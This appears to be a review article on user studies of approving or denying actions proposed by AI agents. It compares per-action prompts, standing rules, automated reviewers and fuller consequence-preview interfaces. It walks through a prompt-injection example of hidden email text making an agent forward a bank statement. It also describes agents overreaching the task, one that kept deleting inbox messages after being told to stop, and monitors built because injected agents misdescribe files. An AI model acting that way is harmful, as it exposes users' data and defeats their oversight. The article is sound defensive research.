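# User studies of approving or rejecting actions proposed by AI agents

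## What an approval prompt asks and how studies score the answers

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by operating other software. The model only reads and produces text, and ordinary code turns some of that text into actions, such as searching an inbox, buying a ticket or running a command. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use the term in this sense, for systems that combine language models with other components to call external tools. Many agents ask the user to allow or deny some actions before taking them. This request is called an approval prompt, and researchers have begun to measure how well people answer it.

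Approval prompts are common in commercial products. Michael and Roesner tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and four asked for approval at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser and did not let the user approve or deny its actions there.

### From a request to a prompt

A tool is an operation that the agent's software can run on the model's behalf. In a tool call, the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient, text and any attachments of an email. The software still has to run the call, so permission can be checked first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes such a check under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. A small program between the agent and the service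 can read each call and apply permission rules before passing it on. Those rules may require an approval prompt, in which case the action waits until the user answers.

Asking the agent to be careful does not replace such a check. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, which a model can fail to follow.

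Suppose a user tells an email agent, "Find the plumber's invoice and reply that I'll pay on Friday." The software passes this sentence to the model with a list of the available tools. The model calls the search tool, and the software runs the search and returns the text of the plumber's email. But an intruder has broken into the plumber's account and added a line under the invoice, in white letters on a white background, telling any assistant to first forward the customer's latest bank statement to records@plumber-billing.example "for verification". This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It can work because the request and the email both reach the model as text. Michael and Roesner regard this mixing of instructions with data as unavoidable in agents.

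If the model follows the planted line, it next outputs a call to the sending tool, with the false address as recipient and the bank statement attached. This agent needs approval to send mail, so the software holds the call and shows a box: "Send email to records@plumber-billing.example? 1 attachment. Allow / Deny." The user asked for an email to the plumber a few seconds ago, and this address looks like the plumber's. To answer correctly, she has to remember that she asked for a short reply with nothing attached, or notice that she has never seen the address before. If she clicks Deny, a second box that looks almost the same may appear for the reply she did ask for, and the correct answer to that one is Allow.

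Sometimes an approval prompt shows no sign of an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note causes the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user permits the sending tool and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break her restriction. Hossain and colleagues argue that a person at a prompt needs to know what she originally allowed, exactly what is about to happen, and how the earlier steps connect the two. In their view, a conventional prompt only partly describes the action about to happen and omits the other two.

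### Injected actions, overreach and dangerous commands

The harmful proposals in these studies differ in what a person must notice to reject them, so a result for one kind does not apply to another. The forwarded bank statement is an injected action, meaning that the agent proposes it because of a prompt injection. The attacker can make it look like part of the task.

An overreach action is anything outside what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker caused it. Yan adapted the idea from AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite for prompt-injection attacks, which separates the assigned task from extra actions that an attacker introduces. Yan's experiment has no attacker, and the simulated agent initiates the extra actions itself. Participants supervised the agent through a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven of its actions served the day's stated goals and seven went beyond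 them, including adding $12 of travel insurance, reading recent bank transactions and calling the airport to confirm a flight.

A reasonable person might welcome some of those, so overreach is harder to score than an attack. Yan therefore uses two separate standards. The first is whether the assigned task required the action. The second is the participant's preference, stated beforehand, about whether the agent should do that sort of thing automatically, only after asking, or never. Under the task standard, approving the insurance is a failure even if the participant was glad to have it, and it counts as much as approving the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

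Some studies of coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's machine, test whether users approve plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, commissioned one such experiment and described it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement arguing for a mode in which the agent stops asking the user each time. Testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage. Anyone who read and understood the command could see the danger, so an approval is hard to blame on information missing from the prompt. Inattention is the likelier explanation, though a tester who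 didn't understand the command could also have approved it.

### The unsafe and legitimate approval rates

The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that people approve. The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, wanted proposals that they approve. A perfect reviewer would have an unsafe approval rate of 0% and a legitimate approval rate of 100%.

The legitimate and unsafe approval rates need to be read together. A person who clicks Allow every time has a legitimate approval rate of 100%, but also an unsafe approval rate of 100%. Clicking Deny every time stops every harmful action but also blocks all the useful work. Hossain and colleagues report both rates because an interface can lower unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything. Suppose a redesigned prompt cuts the unsafe approval rate from 40% to 20% while the legitimate approval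 rate drops from 95% to 75%. The new prompt may have made people warier of all proposals without making them any better at telling good from bad.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, looks like a way to fold both rates into one figure. The trouble is that it depends on how many of the proposals are harmful. If *h* is the harmful share, *U* the unsafe approval rate and *L* the legitimate approval rate, then

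accuracy = *h*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *h*)*L*.

The table applies this to three invented reviewers, each of whom answers 1,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Accuracy if 500 are harmful | Accuracy if 20 are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 98% |
| Denies everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2% |
| Reads each prompt, with some mistakes | 20% | 90% | 85% | 89.8% |

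The person who reads the prompts has much higher accuracy when half the proposals are harmful, but the person who reads nothing has the higher accuracy when only 20 in 1,000 are harmful, despite approving all 20. The rate of harmful proposals also affects how usage logs from real products can be interpreted, because these logs often record approvals but not which proposals were harmful. With 20 harmful proposals in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them all, so a high approval rate cannot by itself be used to distinguish careful users from careless ones.

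Harmful proposals made up half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' study and 7 of 18 in Yan's. Researchers need many of them because a rate based on one or two harmful prompts per person would be very imprecise in a small sample. But this makes the experiments less realistic, since someone who has just seen three suspicious requests has reason to expect a fourth. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who seldom encounter a violation may behave differently from their participants.

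Some studies use other names or measures for these two rates. Yan uses an overreach-blocking rate and a required-completion rate. Where a person decides every action, the blocking rate is 100% minus the unsafe approval rate, but for the group in Yan's study that set standing rules in advance, it also includes actions that a rule blocked without asking anyone. For its experiment, Anthropic published the share of dangerous commands that testers caught, but not the share of harmless commands they rejected. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted an answer of "yes" or "unsure" as perceiving the risk. Because this measures whether people noticed a problem, it should not be grouped with approval rates.

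### Study designs and what participants know

To test whether a fuller prompt helps, a researcher can use a between-subjects design, in which each group of participants sees a different version. In a within-subjects design, every participant sees all the versions, usually in varying order. This design needs fewer people because it compares each participant with themselves, so differences in how trusting people are cancel out. In security research, however, a participant who catches an attack under the first version will be looking for one under the second, which makes the second version seem more effective than it is.

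Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers into separate groups of 20, one for each of four interfaces, and every volunteer answered six benign and six malicious proposals. Each interface therefore has 120 decisions on malicious proposals, but these come from only 20 people, so one volunteer who approves everything accounts for 5 percentage points of that interface's unsafe approval rate. For this reason, they used a statistical model that allows for some people being more inclined to approve than others. The uncertainty around their estimates is wide.

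Li and colleagues combined the two designs. Each of their 303 participants saw only one of three kinds of warning, so that experience with one kind could not affect responses to another. Each participant worked through three attack scenarios, because all nine would have taken more than two hours and fatigue would have distorted the results. In Anthropic's experiment, each of the 1,053 testers saw only one dangerous prompt, so no tester could have become suspicious from an earlier one.

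Participants' beliefs about a study's purpose matter as much as its design. People who know that researchers are testing security will look for traps, so their unsafe approval rate will probably be lower than in ordinary use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, deliberately induced this kind of caution by first asking participants how much privacy mattered to them. They cited earlier research in which such questions made people more cautious for the rest of the task, so their results describe people who already had privacy in mind.

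Other studies tried to hide their purpose, with varying success. Li and colleagues used a tutorial that stressed finishing the task and asked only neutral questions afterwards, but the warnings they were comparing were themselves a hint. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Yan's consent screen described a study of collaboration with an AI assistant. But before the simulated day began, participants answered eight questions about when an agent should act alone, ask first or never act, which may well have made them think about permissions. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study had nothing to do except approve or deny proposals, whereas real users usually have their own work to get back to.

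The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Yan's agent had no access to real accounts, and Anthropic's testers were not working in their own code. People may approve actions more readily when their own accounts or code are not at risk. None of these experiments measured how far the two effects offset each other, so comparing groups within the same study is safer than using any single rate to predict ordinary behaviour.

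### What earlier research led people to expect

Research on older kinds of dialog suggested that people would stop reading prompts that came often and looked alike. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialog across 80,000 users of an online privacy tool and concluded that people used to such dialogs accept them blindly. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues summarise earlier work in which frequent security dialogs led users to ignore them. Warnings can still work, however. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's encrypted connection. The findings on ignored dialogs are the closer match for agents, because a browser shows its warning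 when it has detected a possible problem, whereas an agent's approval prompt also appears before ordinary actions.

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) presented *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, an early experiment on agents, as the first study of how well people oversee the privacy consequences of what agents do. Each of 300 participants received one of six scenarios, such as answering a mother's question about work or posting about an upcoming trip, and wrote a reply. They then read an agent's reply to the same message and, rather than approving or rejecting it, said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or found both good. The agent's replies gave away sensitive information, such as confidential details of the user's job, without any attacker being involved. The survey did not mention privacy until participants had chosen.

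Afterwards, the participants rated how harmful each disclosure was, and Zhang and colleagues used those ratings as the standard. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the participants' own drafts. It rose to 38.4% when counting only those who preferred the agent's reply, and to 55.0% when adding those who found both good and assuming they would have sent the agent's version. The participants compared two finished drafts at leisure, having just written their own reply to the same message, so they were better prepared to assess the agent's text than a user facing an Allow or Deny prompt.

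## Deciding action by action, by standing rule or with an automated reviewer

Users can approve or reject each action when the agent proposes it, set rules beforehand for what the agent may do, or leave the clear cases to an automated reviewer, a model that allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they tried mostly left users to choose between constant requests and automated checks, which users could not always control. In August 2026, Yan compared all three arrangements, varying who decided and when but keeping the description of each action the same, unlike Hossain and colleagues, who varied what the prompt showed.

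### A day of 18 actions

Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, an online research service, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. Each person received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 met criteria Yan had registered in advance. Yan told them to supervise the agent through its day of inbox, calendar and travel tasks as if it were a new assistant. They saw the actions one at a time, each with a plain description that included the amount, recipient or data involved.

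Yan sorted the actions into four categories by their consequences. Five harmless actions fell outside all four.

| Category | Actions the task required | Overreach actions |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Book the $35 airport ride | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 airport lounge pass |
| Send or publish information | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; send a meeting invitation to a colleague | Call the airport to confirm the flight; post publicly that the user is travelling |
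| Delete something | Move a promotional email to Trash; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet |
| Access private information | None | Read recent bank transactions; read private messages |
| No category | Search the inbox for trip confirmations; add the trip to the calendar; correct the time of an event; look up the travel time to the airport; draft an itinerary | None |

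Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Under automated review, 44 people decided only the actions that a model referred to them. The remaining 35 set one standing rule for each category before the day began. An "allow" rule let the agent go ahead without checking, an "ask" rule produced an approval prompt each time, and a "never" rule blocked that kind of action for the rest of the session. The page explained all three settings and preselected none. In this group, the five actions outside the categories ran without a prompt.

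### How much overreach each group let through

People who had to approve or reject each action approved 96 of 238 overreach actions (ones they had never asked for), an unsafe approval rate of 40.3%. They approved 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they were telling the two kinds apart and not just clicking Allow.

The rate varied a lot between actions. The last column of the table below covers only the people whose rule for that category was "ask", since nobody else in that group saw a prompt.

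| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules ("ask" only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 30 of 34 (88.2%) | 37 of 44 (84.1%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Buy a lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 16 of 44 (36.4%) | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
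| Read bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 19 of 44 (43.2%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| Post publicly about the trip | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 13 of 44 (29.5%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport, which is hard to blame on inattention. Without the call, the rate under per-action approval falls from 40.3% to 32.4% (66 of 204). The rates for the other six actions were surprisingly similar. As many people let the agent read their private messages or permanently delete a work record as let it spend $12 on insurance. None of the seven actions involved an attacker or a misleading description, so the 40.3% can't be used to estimate how often people would approve an injected action disguised as part of the task.

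Standing rules gave the weakest protection. In that group, 148 of 245 overreach actions (60.4%) went ahead, either automatically or with the person's approval. In Yan's adjusted estimates, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), or about 1.4 and 1.0 extra unrequested actions per person. After Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant (adjusted *p* = .009), but the difference from automated review fell just short of significance (*p* = .068).

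In exchange, people with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but they did not reliably save time. They spent 128.8 seconds on permissions, including choosing the rules, compared with 142.1 seconds under per-action approval. The adjusted difference was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. They spent about 98 of the 128.8 seconds answering prompts, so choosing the rules used up most of the saving. Yan expects the balance to improve over longer use, because people set the rules once but keep getting prompts.

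These results measure approvals against the assigned task. Yan also compared outcomes with the preferences participants had stated beforehand, and the groups hardly differed. Outcomes matched those preferences 75.2% of the time under per-action approval and 74.1% under automated review. Standing rules scored 3.3 points below automated review, with an interval from 10.8 points below to 4.2 above, although Yan had predicted that standing rules would do better. People in all three groups also reported a strong sense of control, including those whose rules and approvals allowed the most overreach.

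### What the automated reviewer did

The automated reviewer in this experiment could not block an action, only allow it or refer it to the participant. Before the study, Yan had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge each action once from a description of the task, the current request and the action itself, and everyone in the group got the same verdicts. The model allowed 8 actions and referred 10, which were all seven overreach actions plus the airport ride and two minor deletions that the task required. Participants therefore decided on every overreach action, as they did under per-action approval, and an overreach action failed to run only when a participant pressed Deny.

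The reviewer removed eight harmless prompts, so overreach made up 7 of the 10 prompts participants saw, instead of 7 of 18. This might have helped them concentrate. They also had a hint, because they had read in the instructions that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. There is no sign that either helped. Their unsafe approval rate was 46.1%, about 6 points higher than under per-action approval, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

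Yan's reviewer was also unusually good at spotting overreach, at least on these seven actions. If a reviewer wrongly allows an action, the user never gets a chance to stop it. Claude Code's auto mode did much worse in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which presents Conleash, a program that compares each new tool call with the scope of what the user has already approved. Conleash's designers collected 50 real sessions from six developers and labelled 291 of the 1,435 tool calls as going beyond an earlier approval. When they replayed the sessions through auto mode, it allowed 1,428 of the calls and caught 6 of the 291.

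Conleash's designers attribute this to the purpose of auto mode, which is to stop operations that are dangerous in themselves. Deleting a folder in a different project from the one the user had approved looks like ordinary file work. Yan's reviewer instead had to judge whether an action fitted the participant's request. The 291 labels also follow Conleash's own definition of a boundary, which favours Conleash (it caught 278 of them). Still, the two results differ enough that automated reviewers should not be assumed to offer the same level of protection.

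### Most rules postponed the decision

Most of the standing rules people set were cautious. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for everything. Overly permissive rules were therefore not the main reason that standing rules gave weak protection.

"Never" rules blocked 31 of the 245 overreach actions in this group, and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to an approval prompt, where people approved 133 and denied 66. Those approvals accounted for 89.9% of the 148 overreach actions that ran, and 33 of the 35 people approved at least one.

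Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. An "ask" rule leaves the decision for later. The user still gets the kind of prompt that the rule might have spared her, and how much the rule protects her depends on how she answers.

People chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad. Before the day began, each participant had answered two questions about each category, giving 140 pairs of answers for this group. The two answers differed in 66 pairs, and people chose "ask" for 53 of those. For example, someone might let the agent pay a small fee needed for a booking but never want it to buy an optional extra, and no single rule about spending can express that. A firm rule could cause harm in such cases, and the "never" rules did block 11 actions that the task required.

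But broad categories are only part of the explanation. In 22 pairs, people had answered "automatically" twice or "never" twice, so a firm rule would have fitted both answers, but they chose that rule in only 11. The clearest case is private information, where both of the study's actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". They could not have known that no legitimate request for private data was coming, so keeping the option open may have seemed sensible.

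In the message-drafting survey by Zhang and colleagues, 63.7% of participants said they would rather review the agent's message than have it sent automatically. Yet when shown a draft from the agent that leaked private information, only 85 of the 300 participants kept their own version and gave privacy as a reason.

Some of Yan's participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, a person with an "ask" rule saw a prompt for an overreach action after answering "never" to the matching question before the day began. They approved 24 of these actions, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. Yan did not collect their reasons, so they may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or they may just have gone along with the agent.

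### Whether writing rules made people less careful

People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they saw, far more than either of the other groups. They saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the higher rate does not show that writing rules made them less careful. Twelve of the 35 never saw a prompt about private information, and ten of those had forbidden access to it. Those ten were the most likely to have pressed Deny, so leaving them out raises the approval rate.

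In the worst case, people would have denied every overreach action that their rules handled without a prompt, and the group would have approved 133 of 245 (54.3%). The missing prompts could therefore explain at most nearly half of the 26-point gap with per-action approval. The gap with automated review would shrink to about 8 points, which is too small to be sure of with groups this size.

The result of this calculation also varies by action. For bank transactions it leaves 15 of 35 (42.9%), only slightly more than the 35.3% under per-action approval. For the public post about the trip, where only four people's prompts are missing, it leaves 42.9%, compared with 20.6%.

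Several things could explain what remains. People who have just set rules may feel that the agent is already under control, or they may relax because they take a prompt as evidence that the rules are working. The number of prompts is a less likely cause, since people under automated review saw about as few prompts and approved less. But the experiment changed the timing of decisions, the number of prompts and who wrote the rules all at once, so it cannot separate these explanations. The 20.1-point difference in blocking is more reliable, because it counts all seven actions for every participant, whether or not a prompt appeared.

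That comparison depends on the groups being alike, and Yan's recruitment raises some concern about this. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but too few of those who completed the study were in the standing-rules group, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the random stage. The late recruits did not create the result, because the differences were somewhat larger when Yan repeated the analysis with just the 94 people from the random stage. In that analysis, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval (interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than automated review (4.4 to 33.5).

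However, the random stage produced oddly uneven groups of 34, 44 and 16 people. If everyone had had an equal chance of landing in each group, a split this uneven would happen by luck less than once in 100 tries. The analysis includes only people who finished, and more people may have given up when they had to set rules first. If so, those who stayed may have been more patient or agreeable than the people in the other groups, and agreeable people might well approve more of what an agent proposes.

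### Narrower rules and more specific questions

Yan suggests that people might decide more in advance if rules were narrower. For instance, after several approvals for the same recipient, the agent could offer a rule covering that recipient and keep asking about new ones. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a similar idea in a user study with 16 people. Each person worked through three recorded tasks with an ordinary prompt, where "Always Allow" covered every use of the tool, and three with Conleash, where it covered only a limited scope, such as reading files in one project folder. In four of the six tasks, the agent overreached. In one, it sent a project update to an engineering team as asked, then emailed confidential revenue data to an outside contractor and a vendor.

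With Conleash, people chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants showed the same pattern. Their grants let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls run without a prompt. This is decent evidence that people will commit to a rule when it is narrow enough, though one of the researchers watched each session by video call. It is weaker evidence that they were safer. Any step outside the approved scope brought up a new prompt, but the published results don't report how often people refused those steps. Participants in Yan's study often didn't refuse such steps.

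People also settle more decisions when the question is specific. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 203 participants each answered 20 questions about what data an assistant could share with particular tools to carry out a request. A question could cover several pieces of data, and participants answered yes or no for each, either permanently or for that request only. On average they chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7%, so they settled the matter in 44.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% of the rules in Yan's study. The rate of "always share" ranged from 55.6% for entertainment to 22.2% for finance. Part of the contrast with Yan may come from the instructions, because these participants were imagining that they were training a future assistant, which would encourage lasting answers.

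An "always share" answer can also perpetuate a mistake, because a system that followed it would keep sharing the data without asking again. Five of the 20 questions included some data that the task did not need, and every question came with a warning that the agent might collect too much. Participants had earlier selected the data they thought each task needed. When they had wrongly judged unneeded data necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and 30.2% of their answers were "always share". Even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary, they shared it in 37.6% of cases and chose "always share" in 16.6%.

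A broad rule derived from a single decision may also not suit later cases. Yan cites tests of Janus, a framework from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab for trying out permission systems, in which this sometimes happened. The tests used simulated users, so they show that such rules can fail but not how often real users would run into the problem.

Software also has to match each action to the right rule, and it makes mistakes. In three further tasks with Conleash, the 16 participants wrote rules in their own words to protect things such as a private tax document. The program enforced 45 of the 48 rules. The other three failed because their wording, such as "don't touch my photos", was too vague for the program. The participants knew from the task what needed protecting, so these tasks tested the software more than whether people would think to write such rules.

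Yan separately tested a model that sorts tools into consequence categories from their names and descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule for each kind of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Sending its least confident cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The 113 participants never encountered these errors because Yan had assigned every action to its category by hand. Standing rules still gave them weaker protection, even though each rule applied exactly as set.

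## Changing what the prompt shows: arguments, task reminders, sources and consequences

All of Yan's participants read the same descriptions of the agent's actions, so that experiment cannot show whether a fuller prompt would have led them to reject more actions. Designers have proposed several additions to the prompt. The simplest is the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the recipient and the name of the attached file. A task reminder restates what the user originally asked for or forbade. A source label marks where an instruction or data came from, such as the user or a web page. A consequence preview states what the action will bring about, rather than just the command or tool call.

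Hossain and colleagues tested prompts that showed arguments, task reminders and consequences, but not source labels. They compared four interfaces, ranging from a short description of the action to a design called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions in all.

### One request on four screens

In the invoice case, the agent asks to email report.csv, a file of raw invoice rows, to the auditor, although the user allowed only summary totals. The conventional prompt shows the reviewer a short description of the proposed email, which gives little evidence of a problem. The second interface adds the exact arguments. These would reveal if the email were going to a stranger, but here they show only that an approved auditor will receive a file with an ordinary name.

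The third interface adds the user's restriction and a log of everything the agent has done, in order. The evidence is now on the screen, but the reviewer still has to notice that the agent selected raw rows, work out that those rows ended up in report.csv, and see that this breaks the restriction. Some workflows in the study had 12 steps, and the log did not mark which ones mattered.

The ledger contains the same facts as the log. It shows the restriction, quoted, at the top and the agent's history beside a card with the exact tool, file and recipient. Directly above the buttons, a consequence preview shows that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. The ledger highlights the two events that support this statement, and the reviewer can open them to check. It doesn't label the action a violation, because that would have given this group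 a fact that the log group lacked, so the reviewer still has to compare the preview with the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues call the invoice case a cumulative violation because recognising it requires knowing what the agent did earlier. A local violation, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has prohibited, is visible in the proposed call itself. Two-thirds of the forbidden proposals were cumulative.

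### Approvals, time and effort

Unsafe approvals fell with each interface. The workload column gives the average score on a standard six-question rating of how demanding a task felt, and higher scores mean it felt more demanding.

| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% (110 of 120) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
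| Exact arguments | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% (108 of 120) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Arguments, restriction and event log | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% (105 of 120) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% (103 of 120) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People approved 37 fewer forbidden proposals with the last interface than with the first, but only 7 fewer harmless ones. The gap between the approval rates for harmless and forbidden proposals grew from 36.7 to 61.7 percentage points, so people were better at telling them apart with the fuller interfaces. They also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the ledger, compared with 57.1% with the short description.

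At these speeds, a person answering 50 prompts a day would spend about 14 minutes on them with the short description and about 28 with the ledger. The volunteers' sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. Someone who saw the ledger all day might stop reading it, and its advantage over the short description would then shrink or disappear.

### Which addition made the difference

The prompts with the short description and the exact arguments differed in only that one respect, and the unsafe approval rate was 11.7 points lower with the exact arguments. But this is a raw difference between two groups of 20, and Hossain and colleagues give no adjusted estimate for it. They also don't say whether they assigned people to the groups at random. If they didn't, more careful people may have ended up with the fuller interfaces.

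The group that saw exact arguments seems to have approved fewer cumulative violations than expected. Someone who sees only the call should be unable to detect these violations, and so should approve them about as often as harmless actions, which this group approved 90.0% of the time. But the group approved only 52 forbidden proposals of any kind. If it saw the same mix of violations as the others, it faced about 80 cumulative ones, so it approved at most 65% of them, even if it refused every local violation. People must have picked up other clues, perhaps from the wording of the scenarios or from suspicious file names. Such clues would have helped every group, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the information Hossain and colleagues deliberately added.

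Exact arguments are also easier to read in some settings than in others. The study covered email, calendar, cloud document and procurement tasks, where the important arguments are things like recipients and files, but a coding agent's arguments are often commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, counts 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One showed only "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader could not judge it from the prompt. The reports leave out cases where a similar prompt caused no trouble, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

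The third interface lowered the unsafe approval rate by another 10.8 points, but it added the task reminder and the event log together, so their separate effects are unknown. Measuring them would have taken two more groups, one with only the reminder and one with only the log. Even then, the two effects might not add up to the combined one, because a reviewer sometimes needs both. In the invoice case, she needs the reminder to know that the auditor is allowed only totals, and the log to see that the file also contains the raw rows. For a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited supplier, the reminder alone could be enough.

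The reminder may also have helped these volunteers more than it would help real users, because the volunteers were judging someone else's task and the first two interfaces did not show the restriction. A user who typed the restriction a minute ago may well remember it, but a reminder could help a lot if she has forgotten it after an hour of other work. Among papers posted to arXiv since 2025, there appears to be no experiment that varies only a task reminder and counts what people approve.

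The comparison between the log and the ledger is the best controlled, because both interfaces contain the same facts. People using the ledger gave 8.3 points fewer unsafe approvals, or 7.9 points fewer after adjusting for the kind of task, the length of the workflow and other factors. The 95% credible interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. A 95% credible interval contains the true difference with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right. The ledger probably helped, but these data are also compatible with no effect. Legitimate approvals were 1.7 points lower with the ledger after adjustment, with an interval from 10.9 points fewer to 7.5 more, so the ledger might also have led people to reject quite a lot of useful work.

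More participants would have narrowed these intervals. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 75 people per interface for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 32.5% to 24.2%. That calculation assumes each person's decisions are independent, which they weren't. The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media communities. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The ledger's clearest advantage over the log was speed. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with it, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds for this set of scenarios.

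Besides previewing consequences, the ledger moved the restriction to the top, placed the history beside the pending action and highlighted the relevant events. Any of these changes could have contributed to any reduction in unsafe approvals. Highlighting two lines in the ordinary log might have achieved much of the same effect.

The results by type of violation are weak evidence in that direction. A preview that connects earlier steps should help mainly with cumulative violations. People approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log, a difference of 8.8 points. They approved 7 of 40 local violations with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log, a difference of 7.5 points. The benefit was about the same for local violations, where there was little to connect, as expected if it came from a clearer layout or from slightly more careful people in the ledger group.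 With so few decisions, chance could also have produced this pattern.

### When the forbidden data passes through several files

The ledger did comparatively well in long workflows, where a log is most tiring to read. In 12-step workflows, people approved 13 of 60 forbidden proposals with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log.

It did not help with violations that arose from several connected steps. For example, an agent might copy restricted data into one file, use that file to make a second, and attach the second to an email. People approved 7 of 30 such proposals with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account of how the data got there.

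The numbers don't fit that explanation especially well. People with the ledger approved 23.3% of these multi-step violations and 24.4% of the others, while people with the log approved 23.3% and 35.6%. The ledger showed no advantage on the multi-step violations because people with the log did unusually well on the cases that should have been hardest for them. That may be luck, or these scenarios may have contained other signs of trouble. A diagram could still help, but this result gives little reason to expect it.

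### Where a consequence preview gets its facts

The software that writes the preview must detect that report.csv contains raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues use a separate program, a monitor, to record the agent's tool calls and what they do, because an agent that has followed an injection may describe the file as a summary.

The monitor also records each file's ancestry. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor lists everything the agent used to make it, along with the ancestors of those things. Renaming or copying the file doesn't remove the raw rows from its ancestry. A legitimate summary also descends from the raw rows, so the monitor must check how the agent derived the file as well as what it came from. When the record is incomplete, the monitor reports the result as unknown.

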